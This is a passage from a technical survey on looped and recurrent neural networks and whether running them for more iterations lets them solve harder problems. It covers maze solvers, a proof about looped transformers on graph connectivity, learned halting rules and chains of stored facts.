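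Raising the probability from 0 to just 1 per cent sharply increased average accuracy across test mazes of different sizes and with different numbers of loops, most of all for DT-Net. At 1 per cent, only about 15 per cent of the training mazes contain a loop. Some improvement was to be expected because most of the test mazes had loops, but the researchers were surprised that so few loops in training had such a large effect. They suggest that DT-Net may have switched to a different kind of method that can handle loops.

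However, the networks trained on mazes with more loops were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. DT-Net solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly only when its training mazes were also loop-free. Knutson and colleagues could not match the retrained networks to any known algorithm. They found no clear pattern in which mazes the networks solved, except that accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

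In part of this test, the effects of maze size and loops are hard to separate because larger mazes also have more loops. If walls open with a probability of 10 per cent, a 9×9 maze gets 1.6 extra openings on average and a 29×29 maze gets nearly 20. The larger maze therefore has many more places where a network could choose the wrong branch, even though its loops are no more densely packed.

DT-Net and IT-Net did about equally well overall, despite their different designs and training methods. The researchers conclude that the variety of the training data matters more than the choice between these two models. But the designs differed in which changes they tolerated. When neither model was trained on mazes with loops, IT-Net did better on them, and in one example its route was valid but longer than necessary.

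### Correct answers without a settled state

Bansal and colleagues suggested that their maze network works because its internal state approaches a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues tested this by running the original networks for 3,400 iterations on 100 mazes of each size and examining the last 400 states. The mazes all had dead-end starts and no loops.

They treated each state as a point in a space with many dimensions and used topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a set of points. One method counts the separate clusters and the loops that go around a hole. A state that has settled gives one cluster and no loops. A state that alternates between two values gives two clusters and no loops. The table shows how many of DT-Net's 100 runs at each size fell into each group:

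| Maze size | Settled | Alternated between two states | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 15 | 79 | 6 |
| 19×19 | 0 | 88 | 12 |
| 29×29 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| 39×39 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 49×49 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 59×59 | 0 | 98 | 2 |

The other patterns included states that moved back and forth between two loops. PI-Net settled every time, perhaps partly because its solver searches for a fixed point instead of repeating the block.

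DT-Net's answer can stay the same while its state alternates, because many states produce the same answer. Suppose the state is a single number *z*, each iteration replaces *z* with 4 − *z*, and the output head marks a cell as part of the route if *z* is positive. Starting from 1, the state goes 3, 1, 3, 1 and never settles, but the head marks the cell every time.

Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between these patterns and accuracy. One was unlikely to appear within either network, because DT-Net solved all the mazes and PI-Net always settled. Comparing the two networks is still useful, because DT-Net solved mazes without settling, while PI-Net settled on all the 69×69 mazes but did not solve them all.

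This affects the choice of when to stop. A common rule ends the run when the state barely changes between iterations, a condition DT-Net would usually never meet. Stopping when the answer no longer changes would work better here. Training methods that compute gradients by assuming a fixed point may also be unsuitable for such networks.

Later models show similar movement, but its effects vary. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) studied two recurrent puzzle solvers whose states alternate or spiral near a solution. In the one that alternates, removing this motion close to the solution helped the rest of the state settle sooner and didn't change the answer. Removing it before the answer had stabilised made the model less accurate, so the motion seems to be part of the computation at that stage. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found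 that the other solver's final state was unstable in most of its failures on 30×30 mazes. An unsettled state may therefore be a sign of failure in one model but harmless in another.

### What counts as having learned an algorithm

Whether DT-Net has learned an algorithm depends on the standard we apply. The weakest standard is that the network gives the same outputs as a known algorithm, which Knutson and colleagues call emulating it. DT-Net comes close for mazes with dead-end starts, so we can predict both its successes and its failures on new mazes of that kind. But the nearly perfect match on 143,000 mazes did not show what would happen with other starts.

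A stronger standard requires the network to take the same intermediate steps as the algorithm. The FAR AI work *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* retrained Bansal and colleagues' design on 9×9 mazes and plotted its output over 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze. It reports that the network first marks obvious dead ends as off the route, and the start and goal as on it. Both kinds of mark then spread along the corridors, stopping at each junction until only one branch is undecided. This is a variant of dead-end filling, which the author recognised only after working out the method from the plots. However, the evidence is one person's interpretation of the plots for a single maze.

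Zhou and colleagues provide some further evidence from a maze network that Bansal and colleagues released. On average, a pixel's answer last changed after 6.2 iterations in 9×9 mazes and 19.7 in 33×33 mazes. We would expect this increase if the network were filling passages step by step. But their freezing experiment, described earlier, does not fit the simplest version of the method. In dead-end filling, a cell is either filled or open, so freezing it once its state is final does no harm. Freezing the network's pixels as soon as their answers were final stopped it from solving any 9×9 maze, perhaps because a pixel needs a few more iterations to signal clearly to its neighbours that it is filled. The test covered one network and 32 mazes of each size, so it is only a partial check.

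The strictest standard is a correct answer on every valid input. DT-Net fails it, but so does dead-end filling if mazes with loops are valid. A network could therefore match an algorithm at every step and still fail. If only mazes without loops count, dead-end filling passes, but DT-Net still fails because of the start cells. The start-cell failures are the stronger objection to the claim that DT-Net learned an algorithm, since those mazes are the same size as in training and still have only one route.

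Knutson and colleagues define "learn an algorithm" as learning a correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems. By this definition, their answer to whether a maze solver has learned one is "partially". Requiring interpretability seems too strict if we want to know whether a network will work, since it could solve every maze by a method nobody can describe. The requirement makes more sense if we want to know whether we can trust the network beyond the mazes we have tested. No finite set of tests can establish that, but knowing the network's steps would give us a reason to expect it to succeed, or to expect it to fail on mazes with loops before we try one.

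### The simplest rule that fits the training mazes

Knutson and colleagues ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. Dead-end filling and a search for the shortest route give the same answer on every training maze, but dead-end filling doesn't have to compare route lengths. The idea resembles the simplicity bias that led image classifiers to rely on digits and ignore vehicles. It also fits the retraining result, because dead-end filling no longer matches all the training answers once some mazes have loops.

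The start-cell failures complicate this explanation. Dead-end filling works for any start, so a network that had learned exactly that rule would not fail in these cases. Whatever DT-Net learned also depends on the start being a dead end. That might be easier for this network to learn, but testing this would require a measure of simplicity that does not depend on what the network learned, and Knutson and colleagues do not offer one.

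They also suggest that the failures on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one, because both goals led to the same behaviour in training. Here the intended goal is to find the shortest route, but the network removes dead ends. It still does this competently when there are loops, which makes its wrong answers predictable. The comparison fits the start-cell failures less well, since they have no clear pattern and look more like a loss of ability. "Goal" is also a loose term for a network that labels pixels.

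All of this evidence comes from mazes, which Knutson and colleagues chose because it is easy to see how they can vary. They expect similar results on similar tasks but did not test this.

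## How far a network can be run beyond its training depth: a case with a proof

Knutson and colleagues had to infer a maze network's method from its answers. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues calculate what training produces in a much simpler network and what happens when that network runs for longer. Their task is graph connectivity. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. For every pair of vertices, the network has to decide whether a route along the edges connects them. Vertices that can all reach one another form a component.

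### A block that triples its reach

The input is a table *P* with one row and one column for each of the *N* vertices. If the graph consists of separate paths, the row for a vertex between two others has 1/2 in that vertex's own column and 1/4 in each neighbour's. The row for a vertex at the end of a path has 3/4 in its own column and 1/4 in its neighbour's. Each row adds up to 1, so *P* describes a random walk, and row *i* gives the chance of being at each vertex one step after starting at vertex *i*.

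Multiplying *P* by itself gives the chances after more steps. On a path of four vertices, the first row of *P* is 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0. The first row of *P*³ is 35/64, 21/64, 7/64, 1/64, where the last entry is above zero because the walk can reach the far end in three steps. As the number of steps grows, all four numbers approach 1/4. The entries for vertices in other components are always zero. The training target is this limit, which is one divided by the size of the component for connected pairs and zero for all others.

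The network starts with *H*₀ = *P* and applies the same block at every iteration:

*H*ₜ₊₁ = normalise((*H*ₜ*WH*ₜᵀ)*H*ₜ*V*)

*W* and *V* are tables of weights. The part in the inner brackets gives every pair of vertices an attention score, and the rest of the product passes information between vertices according to those scores. The last operation divides each row by its sum. This is a stripped-down transformer block. A standard block would apply the softmax function to the scores, add the block's input back to its output, and process each position separately in a feed-forward layer.

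*H*ₜ appears three times in the product, so each iteration roughly cubes the table, taking it from *P* to *P*³, *P*⁹ and *P*²⁷. Information can travel three times as far after each iteration.

Yang, Huang and colleagues start training with symmetric weights: each table has one value along its diagonal and another value everywhere else. They also assume that the training data contain every relabelling of a graph equally often. They prove that training then preserves this symmetry, and that the output depends on the weights only through a single number, γ:

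*H*ₜ = *E* + γ^((3^*t* − 1)/2) (*P*^(3^*t*) − *E*)

Here *t* is the number of iterations, and *P*^(3^*t*) is the random walk after 3^*t* steps. *E* is a table with 1/*N* in every entry, so it has no information about the graph. The power of γ determines how much of the graph-dependent part remains. If γ is 1, the network computes exactly the random walk. If γ is below 1, the table moves towards *E*, in which every vertex looks connected to every other.

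### Why training leaves a small bias

Suppose training uses *K* iterations, and let *q* be the factor γ^((3^*K* − 1)/2) that multiplies the graph-dependent part at the end. The average training error is

½[κ(1 − *q*)² + δ*q*²]

where κ is the average number of components minus one, and δ is the average squared difference between the random walk after 3^*K* steps and its limit. The first term is the cost of blurring separate components together. The second is the cost of keeping the unevenness that remains because the walk was too short. The error is lowest at *q* = κ/(κ + δ), which is slightly below 1 whenever any unevenness remains.

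In one of the paper's examples, the training graphs consist of eight separate paths of four vertices, and the network trains with three iterations. The walk then has 27 steps, after which the entry for the two ends of a path is 0.244 instead of 0.25. There are eight components, so κ is 7, and δ is about 0.0015. The best *q* is therefore 0.9998, which makes γ about 0.99998.

Such a small bias makes almost no difference at the training depth, where the exponent of γ is 13. After six iterations the exponent is 364, and the network still keeps 99 per cent of the graph-dependent part. But it keeps only 61 per cent after ten iterations, when the exponent is 29,524, and 22 per cent after eleven, when the exponent is 88,573.

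### The useful range of iterations

To turn the final table into answers, the network gives each pair of vertices the score *H*ᵢⱼ/√(*H*ᵢᵢ*H*ⱼⱼ) and calls the pair connected if the score is above a threshold. Yang, Huang and colleagues use a threshold of 1/2 in all their experiments. With this value, they prove that the network classifies every pair correctly if the number of test iterations, *T*, is between two limits:

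*T* > log₃[ln(3*s*) / (−ln ρ)]

*T* < log₃[1 + (3^*K* − 1) ln(1 + *N*/*s*) / ln(1 + δ/κ)]

Here *s* is the number of vertices in the largest component of the test graph, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of *P* below 1, the factor by which the slowest-fading unevenness shrinks at each step of the walk. The lower limit depends only on the test graph and the threshold, and the researchers use it to measure how hard a graph is. The upper limit also depends on what the network learned in training. There is no upper limit if δ is zero, since γ is then exactly 1, or if the whole test graph is connected, since no connection can then be false.

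They tested the network from the example on two paths of 16 vertices. *N* is still 32, *s* is 16 and ρ is 0.9904, so the limits are 5.5 and 10.7. The theorem therefore guarantees correct answers from six to ten iterations. In the experiment, the network got every pair right after six iterations. It missed connections when run for too few iterations and reported false ones when run for too many.

The limits are sufficient but not necessary, so the network may also succeed outside them. We can check this by calculating the scores from the formula for *H*ₜ:

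| Iterations | Lowest score on the same path | Highest score on different paths | All pairs correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.00 | No |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.64 | No |

Five iterations are enough, but after eleven the network fails completely and labels every pair of vertices as connected.

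The network needs more iterations than distance alone would suggest, because a random walk rarely goes straight from one end of a path to the other. The ends of a 16-vertex path are 15 steps apart and three iterations cover 27 steps, but the score for the two ends is still only about 0.0002. The walk's probability has to spread fairly evenly along the whole path, which takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the path's length. Doubling the length therefore adds a little over one iteration.

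### Random graphs and much longer paths

The same rise and fall appears in random graphs, where each possible edge is present with a fixed probability. Yang, Huang and colleagues trained blocks with two, three and four iterations on 8,192 graphs of 128 vertices, averaging about 0.8 neighbours per vertex. They tested each block on 512 new graphs at each of three densities, the highest averaging about three neighbours per vertex. Accuracy rose with more test iterations, then fell as false connections appeared. Blocks trained with more iterations worked over a wider range of test iterations. As in the path example, the networks also succeeded at depths outside the guaranteed range.

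Another experiment used 8,192 vertices divided into paths of equal length, with any leftover vertices on their own. The researchers trained on short paths and looked for the longest length up to which a block solved every size. The longest paths they tested had 4,096 vertices. In the table, "hardness" is the approximate lower limit for the training paths, rounded to a whole number:

| Training path length | Hardness | *K* two below hardness | *K* one below | *K* equal | *K* one above | *K* fixed at 5 |
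|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5 | 18 | 56 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 1,000 |
| 21 | 6 | 32 | 96 | 1,549 | 4,096 | 96 |
| 34 | 7 | 56 | 245 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 56 |
| 56 | 8 | 98 | 618 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 31 |
| 93 | 9 | 173 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 32 |

One more training iteration can make a very large difference. The last column shows that training on longer paths can make the block perform worse if the training depth stays the same. With five training iterations, the block solved paths of up to 1,000 vertices after training on 13-vertex paths, but after training on 93-vertex paths it could not solve even paths of that length.

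These lengths are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the number of test iterations for each block after seeing which worked best. But they used that number for all path lengths rather than adjusting it to each graph.

### How much harder the test graphs can be

A practical guarantee requires choosing the number of iterations before seeing the test graphs, and Yang, Huang and colleagues prove that this is possible. Let *H* (without a subscript) be the hardness of the hardest training graph. Under a condition on how the training error shrinks, there is a test depth *T*, dependent only on the training problem, at which the network solves every graph that has hardness below *T* and the same number of vertices as the training graphs. The number of extra iterations, *T* − *K*, grows in proportion to *H* × 3^(*K* − *H*). For a given *H*, each additional training iteration therefore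 roughly triples this number.

By the theorem, a network trained on paths of length *s* can solve lengths up to nearly *s*² if *K* equals the training hardness, nearly *s*⁴ if *K* is one higher, and nearly *s*^(4/3) if *K* is one lower. These exponents hold in the limit of very long paths and leave out constant factors, so they are a poor guide to particular sizes. The block trained on 13-vertex paths with *K* = 5 solved lengths up to 1,000, although 13² is only 169.

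Rare hard graphs in the training data weaken the guarantee. If a fraction ε of the training graphs are harder than *H*, a second theorem guarantees a gain proportional to the smaller of 3^(*K* − *H*) and ln(1/ε). The value of ln(1/ε) is about 7 for one such graph in a thousand and about 14 for one in a million. Once 3^(*K* − *H*) exceeds ln(1/ε), deeper training no longer increases the guaranteed gain, because the rare graphs still leave some error to fit.

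### The cost of deeper training

These guarantees apply to a network that has finished training, and deeper networks may take far too long to finish. When γ started at about 0.96, blocks with up to four iterations reached its best value, but blocks with six or eight stayed close to the starting value. Higher learning rates either did not help or made training unstable.

The cause is the same power of γ that limits long runs. From this starting point, *q* is about 0.17 with four training iterations but about one ten-millionth with six. When *q* is that small, changing γ hardly affects the output, so the gradient is almost zero. Each update also takes about twice as much computation with eight iterations as with four.

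In another test, Yang, Huang and colleagues trained all 32,768 entries of *W* and *V* with Adam, using small batches of graphs. They tested the blocks on paths, cycles and "brooms", which are paths with extra branches at one end. Starting from γ ≈ 0.96, the block with four training iterations did best on the smaller computing budget. With ten times the budget, the blocks with four and six iterations solved every type of test graph, but the block with eight still did no better than before training. Starting from γ ≈ 0.999, the blocks with four, six and eight iterations all succeeded on the smaller budget.

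However, starting near 1 already solves much of the problem. At exactly 1, an untrained block never makes a false connection, so it can solve any graph if it runs for long enough. The experiments with random graphs and 8,192-vertex paths began training from this value, so the block could already extrapolate before training, and training introduced the bias that eventually makes long runs fail.

Training was essential in the example with 16-vertex paths, where γ started at about 0.957. By the formula for *H*ₜ, the untrained block would have been wrong at every depth, because it would not have connected the two ends of a path until the fourth iteration, when it would also have falsely joined the two paths.

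### When training graphs are beyond the network's reach

The failures with *K* fixed at 5 resemble an earlier result for transformers with a fixed number of different layers. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer that keeps the output of every layer. They proved that *L* layers can solve every graph in which connected vertices are at most 3^*L* steps apart. If the weights are not negative, the network must fail on some graph in which two connected vertices are 3^*L* + 1 steps apart. Distance is the right measure here because the network counts any score above zero as a connection, so the random walk does not have to spread evenly.

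If the weights treat all vertices alike, they split into two parts. One part passes information only along edges by repeatedly multiplying the table of edges, which is a correct general method. The other part ignores routes and tends to classify two vertices as connected if both have many neighbours. This is often right in random graphs but wrong for vertices in two separate, dense clusters.

Both parts grow early in training, because both help with easy connected pairs. After that, the training data determine which one the network relies on. Disconnected graphs penalise the neighbour-counting part for its false connections. But in a connected graph with distances above 3^*L*, the general method can't reach the furthest pairs, and only neighbour counting can reduce the error on them. With enough such graphs, the network learns to rely on neighbour counting. The proof that it learns to rely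 on the general method applies only if the penalty outweighs this reduction in error on average.

Ye and colleagues found the same effect in a standard transformer with two layers. They trained it on random graphs of 20 vertices, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, its accuracy was close to zero, even though the longest distance in these chains is nine, which two layers can handle. When the researchers removed graphs with distances above nine from the training data, the network succeeded on the chains.

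Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer network can handle distances of up to three, and it did best when the hardest training graphs were exactly at that limit. Training on graphs with distances of at most two did not prepare it for chains with a distance of three or more. Including graphs with a distance of four made it do poorly even on short chains, although a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

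The looped block of Yang, Huang and colleagues cannot count neighbours, because every row of *P* adds up to 1 whatever the number of neighbours. The part of its weights that ignores the graph can only add the same amount to every pair. But in both networks, training on graphs too hard for the training depth strengthens the part that ignores routes.

### Which assumptions real transformers break

Transformers in ordinary use break most of the assumptions behind the useful range of iterations. These transformers include the parts that this block leaves out, so an iteration does not simply cube a table. Their weights start from random rather than symmetric values, and they train on finite samples, whereas the proof uses the exact average over all training graphs. The proof also assumes that relabelling the vertices of a graph doesn't change the task, but exchanging the words of a sentence usually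 changes its meaning.

The block also can't accept a graph with a different number of vertices, because *W* and *V* have one row and one column for each vertex. The harder test graphs therefore have longer paths but the same number of vertices, which is an easier change than going from 32-bit to 512-bit strings. The runs with Adam relaxed two of the assumptions by using small batches and letting each weight change separately, but they still started from nearly symmetric weights. Yang, Huang and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to softmax, finite samples or other tasks.

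### Trained blocks with no upper limit

A small error in the weights does not always ruin a long run. Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, studied a similar simplified transformer that has to find the direction in which a set of data points varies most. They proved that the block learns the power method, a standard procedure that starts with an arbitrary direction *a* and at each iteration replaces it with (*I* + *gM*)*a*, rescaled to length 1. The table *M* summarises the data, and *g* is a learned number that grows throughout training.

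Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the two largest eigenvalues of *M*. Each iteration multiplies the remaining error by roughly (1 + *g*λ₂)/(1 + *g*λ₁), which is below 1 if λ₁ is larger than λ₂. With λ₁ = 4, λ₂ = 2 and *g* = 1, this factor is 0.6, and with further training it approaches 0.5. Incomplete training therefore makes the block converge more slowly, but more iterations still bring it closer to the answer. The result holds for any test data in which each point has length 1, provided the starting direction is not perpendicular to the correct one.

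Experiments on linear regression are consistent with this. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformer blocks that were looped only two or five times. The error kept falling when these blocks were looped many more times, including on data whose inputs were correlated differently from those in training.

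Unlike the connectivity block, the power-method block preserves the problem it was given. The learned weights leave the data points unchanged in their own columns, which has the same effect as recall. The connectivity block has no recall, and when γ is below 1 it ends at *E* whatever graph it received.

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves that smooth networks without recall have a more general version of this problem. For almost all weights, the fixed points of such a network are isolated from one another and their locations depend only on the weights, so the input can only influence which one the network reaches. As the network settles, the effect of a small change in the input shrinks exponentially, which makes it hard to train the network to reach the right fixed point.

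In Labovich's experiments, one-layer looped transformers without recall, trained on 32-bit prefix sums, got no 512-bit strings right in any setting tried. According to the theory, a network can have stable fixed points that vary with the problem if it combines recall with normalising the output of every iteration.

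## Looped transformers and language models that vary their depth

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* proves that a block trained on graph connectivity gives correct answers within a limited range of iterations. The proof covers a simplified block, but researchers have looped complete transformers on tasks from copying strings to answering questions in English. Looping saves parameters because one block replaces several. A looped model may also become more accurate as it runs more iterations, up to the number used in training. Neither benefit is easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a model solves problems harder than those in its training set by running more iterations than it did in training.

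### Universal Transformers

An ordinary transformer passes its input through a stack of different layers. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, replaced the stack with one block that runs repeatedly. In iteration *t*, attention first lets every position gather information from the others. A small network, the same for every position and iteration, then updates each position separately:

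*A*ₜ = norm(*H*ₜ₋₁ + *P*ₜ + attention(*H*ₜ₋₁ + *P*ₜ))

*H*ₜ = norm(*A*ₜ + transition(*A*ₜ))

*H*ₜ holds a list of numbers for each position, and "norm" rescales each list. *P*ₜ marks the position and the iteration, so the block can behave differently from one iteration to the next.

On English-to-German translation, the looped model scored 28.9 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 28.0 for an ordinary transformer with about the same number of parameters. This is evidence that a shared block uses its parameters well, but it doesn't show that the block can solve harder problems.

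Dehghani and colleagues also trained models on strings of 40 digits and tested them on strings of 400:

| Task | Whole strings correct, ordinary transformer | Whole strings correct, looped | Symbols correct, looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 3% | 35% | 91% |
| Reversing | 6% | 46% | 96% |
| Addition | 0% | 2% | 34% |

The looped model's copying mistakes must be concentrated in some of the strings. If they were spread evenly, with 91 per cent of symbols right, almost every string of 400 symbols would contain a mistake. The Neural GPU made no mistakes on these tasks, though it had a special training curriculum. The experiment compares models rather than numbers of iterations, so it does not show whether the looped model did better because it ran for longer.

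### Matching the number of iterations to the length

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) made the number of iterations depend on the length of the input in both training and testing. They chose tasks that a model can solve by repeating one simple step. They call these *n*-RASP-L problems, after RASP-L, a small programming language for operations that transformers can learn in a way that generalises to longer inputs.

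One task is to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In each round, the string moves one place to the right, and if the bit that arrives at the answer position is a 1, the running answer flips. For the string 1,0,0,1, the last bit arrives first, and the running answer starts at 0 and becomes 1, 1, 1 and then 0. A string of *n* bits takes *n* rounds. Fan and colleagues wrote similar programs for copying *n* symbols in *n* rounds and adding two *n*-digit binary numbers in *n* + 1 rounds.

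They trained looped transformers on lengths from 1 to 19 and measured the error only after the number of iterations assigned to each length. The block therefore had to produce the answer for a 12-bit string after 12 iterations and for a 13-bit string after 13. A step that brings every string one place closer to its answer meets these requirements, although the training data don't include the correct intermediate states.

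The design has recall and no position markers. The model produces its whole answer at the end instead of one token at a time. This matters for addition because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last digits of the inputs.

The parity models were nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 bits. The copying and addition models were almost perfect on inputs ten places longer than any in training. Ordinary transformers with 20 times as many layers as the looped block failed on these longer inputs. A looped version that always ran for the same number of iterations generally did worse, so the benefit did not come from sharing weights alone. These results are good evidence of easy-to-hard generalisation, because the models ran for more iterations on the longer inputs than on any training example.

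These results assume that someone tells the model how many iterations to run. Fan and colleagues also tried choosing the iteration at which the model was most confident. This worked well when they averaged confidence over all test problems of the same length. When they chose separately for each problem, it worked almost as well for addition, copying, multiplication and listing the distinct symbols in a string, because the correct answer stayed the same for several iterations. It worked less well for parity and for counting ones, where the answer kept changing. In the handwritten parity program, extra iterations add only zeros, which leave the answer unchanged, so the trained parity models had probably not learned exactly that program.

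### Learning when to stop

Dehghani and colleagues had already built a model in which the number of iterations could vary by position. They gave each position a halting unit of the kind Graves invented, and once a position stopped, its state stayed unchanged until the others had finished. On questions about short stories, positions ran for an average of 2.3 iterations when the answer depended on one sentence, 3.1 for two sentences and 3.8 for three.

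The halting unit also helped the model predict the last word of a passage. With it, the model averaged 8.2 iterations and reached a perplexity of 142 (lower is better). Models that always ran for eight or nine iterations reached 202 and 239, so the gain did not come just from more computation. On translation, the halting unit made results slightly worse.

Later researchers often left out Graves's method, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026). The 2021 PonderNet paper, which that paper cites, found the method unstable and sensitive to the setting that trades accuracy against computation. PonderNet instead treats the stopping point as probabilistic.

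In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) argue that the stopping rule also affects what the block learns. They trained Fan and colleagues' architecture, with a three-layer block, on lengths below 20 and tested it on lengths from 20 to 60. They repeated the training 32 times for addition and 18 times for each of three other tasks. Models that did equally well on the training lengths often did very differently on longer inputs.

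They compared four ways of setting the number of training iterations: fixing it at 20, using the input's length, adding a random number from −5 to 5 to that length, and using a learned rule called RL-Halting.

RL-Halting adds a small unit that gives every possible number of iterations a probability, π(τ). For each training example, it draws one number τ, runs the block τ times and measures the error of that answer only. The reward *R* is the error with its sign reversed, and the stopping unit's weights move in the direction

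(*R* − *b*) ∇ log π(τ)

where *b* is a running average of past rewards. If stopping at τ gave a smaller error than usual, τ becomes more likely for similar inputs, and otherwise it becomes less likely. An extra term in the objective stops the unit from settling on a single number too soon. During testing, the model uses the most probable number, up to 30.

The table gives average accuracy on the longer inputs when each model followed its own stopping rule. The figures in brackets count a problem as solved if the answer was right after any of the iterations tested:

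| Task | Always 20 | Equal to length | Length, varied by up to 5 | RL-Halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17.8% (34.2%) | 14.3% (22.1%) | 29.6% (30.9%) | 39.2% (45.0%) |
| Nested brackets | 51.8% (84.6%) | 34.2% (66.6%) | 85.4% (88.2%) | 93.2% (97.5%) |
| Distinct symbols | 24.4% (66.1%) | 64.5% (78.5%) | 68.8% (73.2%) | 77.5% (82.8%) |
| Copying | 33.0% (62.3%) | 43.8% (68.7%) | 54.4% (55.9%) | 41.3% (43.2%) |

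Models trained without varying the number of iterations often found the right answer at some point but did not stop there. Varying the number nearly closed the gap between finding the answer and stopping at it, and made training runs more alike. On nested brackets, the standard deviation of the bracketed accuracy between runs was 33.3 percentage points when iterations equalled length, 18.7 with random variation and 3.6 with RL-Halting.

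On copying, RL-Halting made runs more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 13.2 to 2.7 points, but it was less accurate than random variation. Accuracy on addition was also lower than Fan and colleagues' results would suggest. When the number of iterations equalled the length, average accuracy was at least 90 per cent only at 20 digits, the shortest length outside the training range. It is unclear why the two studies differ so much.

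Some of these models must also have learned a method faster than one symbol per iteration. RL-Halting could use at most 30 iterations, and six of the nine test lengths were above 30, so a model that needed one iteration per symbol could hardly have listed the distinct symbols correctly in more than a third of cases.

Kuo and colleagues suggest that the gradient at each number of iterations has one part shared with neighbouring numbers and another specific to that number. Averaging over several numbers cancels much of the specific part. To test this, they averaged the error over several numbers of iterations instead of drawing one at random, and the runs again became more alike. Varying the number of iterations therefore seems to matter more than choosing it at random, which fits Zhou and colleagues' experiments with the progressive loss.

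### Chains of stored facts

In all these tasks, the input contains everything needed for the answer. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* studies questions whose answers depend on facts stored in the model's weights. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to recall John Lennon, then Yoko Ono. If an ordinary transformer has stored who Lennon married only in its early layers, it can't use that fact after identifying him in a later layer. A looped transformer can look up the fact in the next iteration.

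The first test used questions that combine two facts, drawn from a set of 40,000 invented facts. Five per cent of the facts appeared in no combined training question, so the model saw each of these only on its own. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never learned to combine them. A four-layer block run twice, which has the same effective depth, combined them correctly on a fair share of the test questions, and running it four times made learning faster. The models memorised their training questions first, then learned to answer new questions about familiar combinations of facts, and only much later combined the facts they had seen alone. Sharing weights clearly helped here, but the test questions were no longer than the training questions.

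The next experiment tested longer chains, using 200 invented entities and ten relations. Each question gave a starting entity and a list of relations to follow. Training began with single facts and chains of two. Each time a model reached 95 per cent accuracy on new questions, the researchers added chains one step longer. They stopped when a model could not reach that accuracy.

With a single iteration, the four-layer block learned chains of two or three facts. It learned chains of 13 with six iterations and 16 with either seven or eight. That is about one fact for every two layers of effective depth. A model trained with a random number of iterations between two and eight learned chains of more than 20, although it averaged only about four iterations.

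The model with random iterations needed 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four facts, but each further fact in the curriculum took about 8,000 steps or fewer. When a model that had learned chains of 20 was trained only on chains of 21, it passed 90 per cent in as few as 50 steps. The researchers conclude that the hard part is finding the general rule, which is then easy to extend. The sudden change resembles grokking, though here short chains came first because the researchers ordered the training that way, not because of SGD.

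When the models ran for the number of iterations used in training, none of them handled longer chains than they had learned. With more iterations, the model trained with six iterations went from handling chains of 13 facts to chains of 17, and the one trained with eight went from 16 to 24. Models trained with four iterations or fewer did not improve.

The model trained with eight iterations had also seen longer chains in training, which could explain why it generalised further. The researchers therefore trained a new set of models on chains of up to 12 facts. The model trained with six iterations generalised to chains of 14 facts and the one trained with eight to 19, so the number of training iterations matters even when the data are the same. A model trained with a random number of iterations also reached 19. This is easy-to-hard generalisation over a modest range, since the longest chains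 solved were about one and a half times as long as the longest in training.

Overthinking is one reason for the limit. Beyond about 15 iterations, the model trained with random iterations made no further progress on longer chains. For these chains, the correct answer's greatest lead over the other answers was smaller, so less deterioration was enough to erase that lead. Recall did not solve the problem in this task. The results also depended on the starting weights. With ordinary random weights, five runs of the same model ranged from no gain to clear gains followed by overthinking. For the main experiments, the researchers set some starting weights to zero so that the block initially left its input unchanged.

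They had earlier seemed to have much greater success, with models trained on chains of up to 40 facts answering questions about chains of 80. To check this, they replaced parts of a model's internal state with the state from another question. Only changes near the last few relations had much effect on the answer, so the model was ignoring most of the chain. In that dataset, a relation could lead from two entities to the same third one. Once two chains merge in this way, their starting points no longer affect the answer, and after many steps the last few relations nearly determine it. Adding facts to the start of a long chain therefore barely made the question harder. In the final dataset, no relation leads two entities to the same one, so chains never merge and the answer always depends on the starting entity.

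In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) tested looped transformers on three kinds of chain, including paths through a network of facts, and found that the models could extend to longer chains without explicitly representing each intermediate result. Even real success on longer chains therefore does not show that a model works through every step. A method that skips steps can still be correct. The doubling method for the prefix sum skips most of the intermediate steps and works for strings of any length.

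### Small recursive puzzle solvers

The Tiny Recursive Model and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, two small networks from 2025, also improve an answer by reusing their layers. High scores on new puzzles like those in training do not show that such networks can solve harder ones. Of the two Sudoku experiments with Tiny Recursive Models described earlier, only the one by Tran and colleagues tested puzzles harder than those in training, and extra depth hardly helped.

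Kuo and colleagues list the Hierarchical Reasoning Model among designs whose repeated computation helps them extrapolate. Their own results are a reason for caution, because a single looped design extrapolated in some training runs and failed in others.

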